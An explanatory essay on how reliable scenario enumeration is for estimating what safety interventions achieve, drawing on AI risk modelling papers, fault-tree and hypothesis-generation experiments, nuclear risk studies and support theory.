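# How reliable is listing imagined scenarios as a way to estimate what safety interventions achieve?

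## What does it mean to estimate an intervention's effect by listing scenarios?

In scenario enumeration, an analyst estimates how likely an event is by listing the ways it could happen and judging how likely each one is. Engineers developed the method in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers now apply it to catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. The result is usually a probability of disaster, but the analyst can also estimate what a safety measure would achieve by judging how likely it is to stop each scenario on the list.

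People list scenarios mostly because they can't use better methods. A company can test a vaccine by giving it to half of its volunteers, giving the other half a placebo and counting the cases in each group. Nobody can run that trial on a catastrophe, and there are no past cases to count either. An actuary can check a flood model against flood records, but the events that AI risk models describe have not happened, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their account of a workshop with 22 experts.

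Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding text of risk analysis, that a probability can have meaning even for an event that has never occurred. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To define the scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower, and the person can use the same scale for a one-time event. This defines what the number means, but the number can still be wrong.

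### The procedure and its formula

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the pathways. A pathway is one chain of events that ends in the catastrophe.
2. Give each pathway a probability, assuming that nobody adopts the intervention.
3. Give the intervention an efficacy on each pathway, meaning the probability that it blocks a pathway that would otherwise have led to catastrophe.
4. Multiply each probability by its efficacy and add up the results.

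The probability in step 2 is often the product of several probabilities. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first (Paté-Cornell, 2025, *Quantitative Risk Analysis*). If a pathway has three stages with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 50%, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, the whole pathway has a probability of 4%.

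No list is complete, and critics of the first big reactor safety study made much of this: they worried about the accidents that its writers had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding one more line, "other", for everything not on the list. This is the residual category, and it needs a probability and an efficacy like any other line. Write p₁ to pₙ for the probabilities of the listed pathways, e₁ to eₙ for the efficacies, and p₀ and e₀ for the residual category. Then:

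Baseline risk: R = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + p₀

Amount removed: A = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ + p₀e₀

Relative risk reduction: A ÷ R

The amount removed, A, is the absolute risk reduction. Its unit is the percentage point.

Adding the probabilities is valid only if the pathways do not overlap. Kaplan and Garrick state this condition in a footnote, saying that the same event must not appear in two categories. Overlap causes little error when the probabilities are small. Four independent pathways at 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% add up to 10%, while the chance that at least one occurs is 9.7%. At 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the sum is 100%, while the chance that at least one occurs is about 70%.

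The formula also makes two less obvious assumptions. It assumes that no measure makes a pathway more likely, because efficacy is a probability and cannot be negative. It also assumes that an attacker blocked on one pathway will not try another, though a real attacker may. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of most current risk models, which depict one attack against one fixed defence even though real attackers and defenders keep adapting.

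The chemical industry routinely uses a closely related procedure called layer of protection analysis. Companies developed it in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published the standard book on it in 2001. An engineer picks an accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. That failure probability is one minus the safeguard's efficacy. If a pump fails once in ten years and the two safeguards behind it fail one time in ten and one time in a hundred, the accident should happen about once in 10,000 years, provided the safeguards fail independently. The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes, but they happen too rarely to provide the kind of failure data that engineers can collect on pumps and valves.

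### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a rule that AI companies must guard their models against theft and screen how customers use them. An analyst lists four pathways to catastrophe and, for simplicity, sets the residual category, which covers all other pathways, to zero.

| Pathway | Probability | Efficacy of the rule | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Criminals steal a model and attack with it | 4% | 80% | 3.2 |
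| B. A paying customer misuses a model | 3% | 50% | 1.5 |
| C. A model escapes its developer's control | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |
| D. A state builds a dangerous system in secret | 1% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Total | 10% | | 4.9 |

The rule removes 4.9 of the 10 percentage points, a relative risk reduction of 49%, and leaves a risk of 5.1%. Even in this example, the scenarios can overlap. If thieves steal a model and then lose control of it, the case fits both A and C, and the analyst has to decide which one to count it under.

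The 49% is an average of the four efficacies, weighted by each pathway's share of the total risk (40%, 30%, 20% and 10%). It therefore depends on those shares but not on the size of the total risk. Three people who accept the same shares and efficacies but put the total risk at 1%, 10% and 50% will all estimate that the rule removes 49% of the risk, which is a reduction of 0.49, 4.9 and 24.5 percentage points respectively.

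The claim that a measure halves the risk is much weaker than it sounds, because an official weighing the measure against its cost needs to know the absolute reduction in risk. That reduction depends on how likely the catastrophe is without the measure, which people disagree about.

### Where judgment enters

The formula only multiplies and adds its inputs, and every input is to some degree someone's opinion. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for putting numbers on AI risk, but they concede that this always involves judgment and warn against giving figures extra weight because they look precise.

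The choice of which scenarios to list is the least visible of these judgments. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build scenarios for AI-assisted cyberattacks by combining types of attacker, target and method. This gives 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they narrow the set by looking at past attacks and removing whatever seems implausible. This filter is sensible but would tend to remove strange, new kinds of attack, so they add some novel scenarios back in to compensate.

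The next step is to assign probabilities to the scenarios. Murray and colleagues use historical rates where they can and ask experts for the rest. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that exact figures are available for events without a history, and ask assessors only to choose a broad band, such as an order of magnitude.

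Murray and colleagues ran one small check on the quality of judgments like these. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasoning, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with plenty of incident data. It shows that an expert can spot a planted error, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were correct.

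Efficacies are even harder to estimate, because they concern what would happen in a world with the measure in place. The residual category requires estimates of both its probability and the measure's efficacy against it, e₀, although nobody has named the scenarios it contains. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that an accident of the "other" kind has by definition not happened yet, which is evidence about its probability. A thousand plant-years without an event suggest a rate below roughly three in a thousand per year. This helps less when there are few comparable years on record, as with a technology that changes every few months. For e₀ there is not even this kind of evidence, and the analyst has to estimate how well a measure would block a pathway they cannot describe.

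### Calibration, and why one catastrophe cannot test it

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the events to which she gives a 20% chance should happen. Calibration is easy to check for rain forecasts because every day brings a new result.

The usual score for such forecasts, the Brier score, also comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed a dispute, by then more than fifty years old, over how to grade weather forecasts. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the version for yes-or-no events, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

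Anna and Ben forecast rain for ten days, and it rains on two of them. Anna gives a 20% chance every day. Her squared error is 0.64 on each wet day and 0.04 on each dry one, so her Brier score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Ben gives 40% on the first five days, which include both wet days, and 0% on the other five. His score is better, at (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.12. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that constant base-rate predictions like Anna's pass the calibration test but give people little to act on.

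The 10% forecast in the worked example has a squared error of 0.81 if the catastrophe happens and 0.01 if it does not. In the second case, a forecast of 1% scores better, at 0.0001. But even if 10% was exactly right, we should expect no catastrophe nine times out of ten. One outcome therefore cannot show which forecast was closer to the true probability, and there will not be a second outcome to score.

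The estimate of the intervention's effect is harder to test. Suppose the government adopts the rule and nothing terrible happens. The chance of that outcome was 90% if the rule is useless and 94.9% if it works as estimated. The outcome is only about 1.05 times as likely under the analyst's estimate as under zero effect, so it provides almost no evidence for the estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't stand in for the missing test, mainly because nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough for skill to carry over. They also imagine two forecasters who know every true probability and report it, except that one never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on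 the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores who was better. Much of that number comes from having them forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives something closer to a hundred thousand. That is still far more than a person makes in a lifetime, so the objection stands for probabilities well below 1%. It is much weaker against an estimate of 10%, because ordinary forecasting questions give plenty of practice at that level.

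Jackson and colleagues also point out that nobody can show a model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, and the model's purpose is to avoid those outcomes. Some of their workshop's suggestions, such as varying the inputs to see whether the answer changes a lot, test whether a model is stable and coherent, but a stable model can be wrong. People can still test the parts of the method on questions with known answers, checking whether the lists are complete and whether the judged probabilities and effects match what happened.

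### Discovering risks, testing plans, producing numbers

Much work with scenarios needs no such test. Some of it aims to discover risks, and finding one overlooked danger can make the exercise worthwhile even if the list misses many others. Both Murray and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues say that building a risk model is useful before anyone attaches a number to it, because the process exposes hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps at which a pathway could be cut.

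Others use scenarios to test plans. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to ask how to respond once a failure has occurred, even a rare one. A town can rehearse a flood without knowing whether the yearly chance is 1% or 5%, and the rehearsal can show that the evacuation route crosses a bridge that would be under water.

The question of reliability arises when scenario lists are used to produce numbers, since a figure such as 49% can be wrong in a way that a rehearsal cannot. Missing scenarios are a minor defect in a search for new dangers, but they make a total wrong unless the residual category happens to make up the difference. The experts at the workshop thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk for this reason. Jackson and colleagues consider such partial estimates poor grounds for declaring a system safe, but still valuable for comparing interventions. That holds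 only if the interventions work about as well against the missing scenarios as against the listed ones, and the list itself is no evidence that they do.

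## How many of the real pathways do such lists contain?

Nobody has a full list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so an analyst's list can't be checked against one. Psychologists have instead asked people to make lists on subjects where a fuller list exists, such as the faults that stop a car from starting. Engineering offers a second kind of evidence, because engineers have spent more than half a century listing the ways reactors and chemical plants could fail, and a few of those plants have since failed.

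### A car that will not start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the main results. College students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and delay a trip by at least a minute. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

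The experimenters showed the full tree to 93 students. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Removing branches from the diagram does not change why cars fail, so the students with the shorter trees should have moved the missing failures to "all other problems". On the full tree, starting, ignition and mischief accounted for 39.0% of failures and "other" for 7.8%. Students who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but on average they put 14.0% there. The experimenters also gave the task to professional mechanics, with similar results.

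| Judges | Branches cut | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if all the missing failures had moved there | "Other" as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches still listed. Among the students, cutting the starting, ignition and mischief branches raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%. A device that prevents every battery fault would therefore be expected to prevent 43% of starting failures according to the shorter tree, but only about 26% according to the full one. Omitting causes inflates the estimated relative risk reduction of any measure aimed at a listed cause and leaves out the benefit of any measure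 aimed at a missing one.

In a second study, people with the shorter trees also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. An incomplete list can therefore lead people to underestimate the total risk and overestimate the share of it that a measure removes. These errors partly offset each other in the estimate of absolute risk reduction, but they may not cancel out.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. Still, the mechanics missed more than half of it. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so the size of their advantage over the students is uncertain.

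The results show that people's estimates depended on the diagram they saw. The experimenters did not compare any of these estimates with repair records, so the ones from the full tree may also have been wrong.

### Why the missing branches go unnoticed

The result could simply reflect trust in the researcher. A student who receives a neat diagram may assume that it shows all the main causes, and in that case a small "other" is reasonable. Some causes may also fit more than one branch. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter could count as a battery fault or a starting-system fault, so if the starting branch is removed, some of its faults can properly move to the battery branch.

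Availability is the explanation that should worry a risk analyst. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and an unlisted cause may not come to mind at all. According to support theory, a general account of probability judgment, people also give more weight to a possibility once someone has spelled it out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and in separate tasks had people think of causes of the fault and sort causes into categories. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity in the causes or categories added to the problem when the tree's designer could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall in "other", although participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree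 looks like.

If credibility had been the cause, the car experiment would have little bearing on listing scenarios, because an analyst who writes her own list has no researcher to trust. Availability affects her just as much, since her list can only contain what came to mind. Ambiguity also affects her list, as with the thieves in the worked example who lose control of the model they stole.

### Lists that people write themselves

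The students in the car experiment worked from someone else's list, but Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied people who had to write their own. They ran about thirty experiments for the US Office of Naval Research between 1977 and 1983. They called the task hypothesis generation, which means thinking of everything that could explain a given set of facts, as doctors do with symptoms. Gettys became interested in it through conversations with a navy researcher about detecting threats and preventing crises.

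In one task from *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980), participants saw one or more courses that a student had taken and listed the subjects in which the student might be majoring. The researchers used 166,858 enrolment records to calculate the true probability of each major given those courses, so they could score a list by the probability that it contained the right answer. This is fairer than counting entries, because leaving out only unlikely majors lowers the score very little.

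The average list had a 33.5% chance of containing the student's major. According to *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983), a perfect list would have scored 90.6% rather than 100%, because the experimenters had told people to skip any major with less than a 2% chance. Groups of four who discussed the problem scored 42.7%, while the combined lists of four people who had worked alone scored 54.0%. By this measure, a four-person discussion did as well as combining the separate lists of 1.8 people.

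Expertise helped even less. In another experiment with this task, curriculum advisers, whose job was to help students choose courses, scored 50.6%, compared with 47.7% for students. A perfect list would have scored 88.9%.

Car mechanics did no better than undergraduates at listing what might be wrong with a car. In Mehle's *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, both groups read descriptions of a malfunctioning car and thought aloud about possible causes. Gettys and colleagues report that mechanics from the university's motor pool named 3.36 causes per problem and undergraduates 3.43. When Mehle combined everyone's lists and removed the illogical entries, he had 17.8 causes per problem, so a typical person had found about 19% of them. Adding a statistical estimate of the causes nobody named raised the total to 21.5, which lowers the share to 16%.

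These shares count causes without weighting them by probability, and Mehle could not tell whether the missing causes were likely or far-fetched. A list with a fifth of the causes may hold much more than a fifth of the probability if people think of the common ones first. In the experiment with majors, where the probabilities were known, the average list captured 37% of the probability that a perfect list would have held, so adding up the items on such a list would still give a poor estimate of the total.

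### How complete people think their lists are

Mehle also asked people how likely it was that the true cause was on their list. If all their answers had been right, the probabilities of the causes on the combined list would have added up to about 5, but the probabilities of a complete set of rival explanations can only add up to 1.

Gettys and colleagues attribute both the short lists and the overconfidence to the same failure of memory. To judge how much is missing from a list, people have to think of what might be missing, which they have just failed to do. The researchers tested this explanation with the task about majors. Asking people to name candidates for the "all other majors" category, or showing them some, made them less overconfident about the majors already listed. People who had written their own lists were more overconfident than people given one by the experimenters, perhaps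 because those who wrote lists had already used up their ideas.

An analyst estimating the residual category is likely to make the same mistake. Running out of ideas feels like having covered every possibility, so she is likely to make the category too small just when her list is short.

People also tend to leave out related possibilities together. In another of the Oklahoma experiments, people had to guess what an unknown place was. The clues were that most visitors stay only a short time, the place has unusual smells, and it opens only during business hours. People who had first heard that it might be a bakery tended to suggest restaurants, fruit stands and flower shops. Those who had heard that it might be a dump were more likely to suggest chemical plants and public toilets. The first idea determined how they read the clues, so they missed whole groups of similar answers.

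Clustering harms an estimate of what a safety measure achieves more than random gaps do. If the listed pathways were a random sample, the measure's average efficacy on them would be a fair guide to its efficacy on the rest. But if an analyst has thought mainly about thieves and careless customers, her list will be full of pathways that security rules block, and the missing ones will probably be of some other kind.

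### Listing actions and goals

An analyst who asks how an attacker might get round a defence is listing actions rather than explanations. Gettys called this act generation, and studied it using a problem every student at the University of Oklahoma knew, the shortage of parking. The average participant suggested 11.2 things the university could do. Other people rated the suggestions on a scale where the best one scored 100, and only about 2.5 of each participant's suggestions scored above 45. The participants' combined list contained at least 25 suggestions that scored above 45.

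Nearly two thirds of the participants proposed a multi-storey car park, which was getting a lot of attention in the student newspaper. Only 7% proposed the highest-rated idea, improving the campus trolley and bus service. When Gettys asked a later group how many good ideas they had missed, they typically said about three, but the true number was above twenty. Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure, which a patient can have without noticing. Offering people up to a dollar for each good idea made no difference to their scores, so laziness does not explain the omissions.

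The ratings were opinions, and other raters might have preferred the car park. But Gettys got much the same result with ratings from students and from people who knew the subject well. The result was also similar for a quite different problem, how to house a friend who had no money.

One group did much better. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked twelve psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting talented students. They typically worked for about 90 minutes in a first session, and all had at least a week afterward to add to their lists. They produced an average of 26 different ideas each, about twice as many as participants in the earlier studies, and nine of the twelve had at least one highly rated idea in every broad category.

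Their knowledge of graduate school may not have been the reason. They again beat a group of undergraduates on a second problem, where that knowledge was of little or no use. They also scored about twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, so they may have been good at coming up with ideas. Engelmann and Gettys leave the effect of expertise open.

These twelve people's combined list had 180 different ideas. The average person had about 14% of them, despite having something in nearly every category. A list of broad headings, such as theft, misuse and loss of control, can therefore be nearly complete when the list of specific pathways is not. Broad headings are enough for discussing what to worry about, but judging efficacy requires the specific pathways, since whether a measure prevents loss of control depends on how control is lost.

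People leave things out even when listing what they themselves want. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), MBA students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a prepared list of 28, and marked which of these they had already written down. The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. Across three studies, people omitted nearly half of the objectives that they later called relevant.

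A prepared list can make an objective seem relevant to people who would otherwise never have cared about it, which would exaggerate the omissions. To allow for trivial items, Bond and colleagues had the students rank their ten most important objectives. On average, the students had not thought of four of the ten. Among the students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed the most important one. They had done better on the top five than on the rest, but they had still missed important objectives.

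### Do professional teams find the same failures?

Safety engineers have methods meant to compensate for this weakness of memory. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team divides a process into steps and asks how each step could go wrong, how serious and how frequent each failure would be, and whether anyone would notice it. For *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two hospital teams in the same British health trust each analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described the process in much the same way, but only 17% of the failures they identified were common to both. They also scored the failures differently, so they would have spent money on different ones.

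If both teams had found nearly every failure, their lists would have largely matched. They didn't, so at least one list had large gaps, unless the teams often described the same failure in different words or at different levels of detail. Comparing two teams' lists can't show how many failures exist in total.

Chemical engineers usually use a more structured method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the drawings of a plant section by section and applies a fixed set of guide words to each one, asking what would happen if there were no flow, more flow, reverse flow and so on. The guide words prompt the team to consider some scenarios it might otherwise forget. They help most with hazards that arise from a deviation in something on the drawings, and less with a new kind of sabotage or a change in how managers run the plant.

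Analysts who agree on a list of accidents must still estimate how often each one will happen. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven teams that had each analysed the same ammonia storage facility. The teams gave very different frequencies for the same accidents, but those that worked with probabilities agreed fairly well on which accidents were the most important. This gives some support to the view that a risk model can rank dangers, and perhaps interventions, even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable.

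Computers do much of the listing for nuclear plants. A program takes the fault trees for each safety system and works out which combinations of component failures would lead to an accident. There can be far too many to process, so it drops those below a probability threshold. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, use a simple calculation to show how this can go wrong. Suppose the program keeps a thousand combinations with a probability of one in a billion each, and drops a million combinations that are each a hundred times less likely. The total probability is one in a million for the combinations it keeps and ten in a million for those it drops, so the model misses about nine tenths of the risk.

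That example is hypothetical, but Epstein and Rauzy also used an exact method to recalculate a real nuclear model with 181 accident sequences. The standard approximations gave wrong results for a significant proportion of them, though Epstein and Rauzy warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single model. Their arithmetic applies to any list that keeps only the most likely entries. An analyst who lists the ten most plausible AI catastrophes may choose the right ten and still capture only a small part of the total probability, if there are enough unlikely catastrophes.

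Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had overlooked a pathway. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it undermines any calculation that treats the safeguards as independent.

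### The Reactor Safety Study and its record

The most ambitious list of this kind is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two American reactors in detail and used them to represent the country's first hundred. They estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation.

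The Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The reviewers reported in 1978 that an analyst cannot prove mathematically that a fault tree is complete, and can at best give good reasons to think the omissions are small. In a passage that Slovic and colleagues quote, they also wrote, "we are certain that the error bands are understated", but they could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inconsistent treatment of uncertainty.

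The study's narrow error bands came from a procedure that tends to produce overconfidence, as Slovic and colleagues point out. When people give a range that they think has a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did.

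Despite their criticism, the reviewers recommended that the Commission use fault trees more widely, and the Commission published *Fault Tree Handbook* partly in response (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

Reactors have since run long enough for a rough test of the total. Since 1975, three major accidents have melted cores at nuclear power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. Power reactors worldwide have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years in total. At the study's rate, that should have produced one such accident.

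Three accidents instead of one is fairly weak evidence that the estimated rate was too low. If accidents occur independently at a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in 20,000 reactor-years is about 8%. Critics who made the comparison just after Fukushima, with about 14,500 reactor-years on record, would have got about 4%, but ending the count right after an accident always makes the record look worse. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as separate accidents also makes it look worse, although a single tsunami caused all three.

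Defenders of risk analysis also call the comparison unfair because Rasmussen's team modelled American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American reactors have had one such accident in a little under 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about one in five, so one accident is unsurprising. The defenders add that operators and regulators made changes after each accident, so the historical rate may overstate the present one.

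The study's list included the general pathway of the Three Mile Island accident. It had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and the accident involved both. But the operators repeatedly misread what was happening in the reactor, which Slovic and colleagues attribute to poor training and a badly designed control room. They cite the accident as an example of experts failing to consider how people can defeat a technical system.

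The record therefore does not show that the study was badly wrong for the reactors it covered, but it does not confirm the study either, since a true rate three times higher would fit the American experience even better. After half a century, thousands of reactor-years and much expensive analysis, the total is still uncertain by at least a factor of three.

### What the engineers had to work with

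AI risk analysts have much less data to work with. Vesely and colleagues advise engineers to break a system down until they reach parts that have failure data. Engineers can then use those data to calculate how often an accident would happen, even if it never has. Some steps in an AI-assisted cyberattack have such data, but there are no failure statistics for the pathway in which a state secretly builds a dangerous AI system, however finely an analyst divides it.

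Reactors also run for years, and most of their failures stop well short of a meltdown. The fire at Browns Ferry did not melt the core, but engineers learned from it that one fire can disable several safety systems if their cables run side by side. Minor failures of AI systems can likewise reveal pathways missing from a list, provided the catastrophic pathways begin with something that also happens on a small scale. They give no warning of pathways that only become possible once systems are much more capable.

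The biggest difference may be that a reactor has a fixed design. Vesely and colleagues consider it futile to analyse something that cannot be clearly identified, and contrast Dante's Inferno with the plumbing in a house. An engineer can list the plumbing's parts and boundaries. The future of AI is somewhere between the two, since its parts include models that do not exist yet and the companies, governments and criminals that will use them.

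They also insist that a system whose design has changed is a new system that needs its own analysis. An intervention always involves such a change, so the analyst needs to list the pathways that exist with the measure as well as those that exist without it, because the measure may open up new ones. Slovic and colleagues mention dams and levees, which make floods rarer but also give people a false sense of security, so they build more on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before the dams were built. An analyst who listed only the earlier floods would have found that the dams block most of them, and would have missed the added damage.

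## Does splitting an event into scenarios change its judged probability?

An analyst with a complete list still has to assign a probability to each entry, and her total depends partly on how finely she has divided the event. She could estimate the chance of "a flight delay", or of "a delay caused by bad weather, a technical fault or anything else". Psychologists call replacing a general description with a list of its parts "unpacking". Both descriptions cover the same delays, so they should get the same probability, but people often give them different ones.

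### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed the standard explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is its share of the support:

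P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking A into a list of scenarios usually raises its support, s(A), and therefore its judged probability, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the named ones more prominent. Unpacking B usually lowers the judged probability of A.

In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky refined the theory by distinguishing between judging a list as a whole and judging its parts one at a time. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write the refined version as two inequalities, where A₁ and A₂ are the parts of A:

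s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing an event's parts can raise its judged probability, and judging each part separately can raise the total further. Psychologists call this subadditivity. It is implicit when people give a general description a lower probability than a list of its parts, and explicit when they give the list a lower probability than the sum of their separate judgments of the parts.

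Suppose a traveller has 6 units of support for "my flight will be on time" and 4 for "it will be late", so she puts the chance of a delay at 40%. If someone asks her about a delay "caused by weather, a fault or anything else", her support for a delay rises to 6 and her estimate rises to 50%.

Now suppose she judges the three causes separately, and each has 3 units of support. The alternative to a weather delay includes an on-time flight (6 units) and the other two kinds of delay (3 each), for a total of 12. But "anything except a weather delay" is a general description, so it gets less support than its parts do when listed separately. If it gets a quarter less, it has 9 units, and she gives each cause a probability of 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

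| What the traveller judges | Calculation | Chance of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| "Late" | 4 ÷ (4 + 6) | 40% |
| "Late because of weather, a fault or anything else" | 6 ÷ (6 + 6) | 50% |
| Each of the three causes separately, then added up | 3 × [3 ÷ (3 + 9)] | 75% |

Scenario enumeration follows the last row, where the theory predicts the highest total.

In Tversky and Koehler's best-known experiment, one group of students put the chance that a death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

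### Doctors and search planners

Doctors and other people who estimate probabilities at work show the same effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had a form that also listed appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short form.

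Most of the extra 19 points came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. If the answers added up to 100% as instructed, ectopic pregnancy fell only from about 19% to 15%. An analyst therefore can't correct a short list by shrinking all its entries in proportion, because the omissions may have inflated some much more than others.

In a second experiment, 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four possible outcomes.

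| Outcome | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the total should have been 100%. The physicians may have assumed that a researcher who asks about an outcome has some reason to think it likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this could contribute, but they give three reasons why it is not the whole explanation. First, the physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. Second, in earlier experiments outside medicine, the effect appeared even when people knew the researchers had picked the possibility at random. Third, when 149 medical students in Toronto judged either the same patient's chance of surviving his stay or his chance of dying during it, the two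 averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people overestimated whatever they were asked about, that total would also have been above 100%.

A longer list of possibilities can change decisions as well as probability estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids for lupus, and asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan. 20% said yes when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four conditions affecting the brain. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

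In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) studied 32 men trained in planning searches for missing people. Search planners divide the search area into segments and give a probability to each segment and to a residual category, the "rest of the world", which covers everywhere outside the area. Hill showed the men a map and described a fictional missing deer hunter. Half of them then considered five ways he could have left the search area, while the other half considered the five segments inside it.

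The planners who considered the ways out initially estimated a 19% chance that he had left. Their probabilities for the five ways out added up to 72%. When Hill asked them again for the overall chance, they said 22%.

Thinking about the pathways changed the planners' overall estimate by only three points, which would hardly affect a search. Suppose they search the whole area, with an 80% chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and don't find him. A planner who started at 19% should now think there is a 54% chance that he has left, and one who started at 22% should think 59%. But an analyst who listed the five scenarios and added up their probabilities would start from 72%, even though the planners themselves did not believe that figure.

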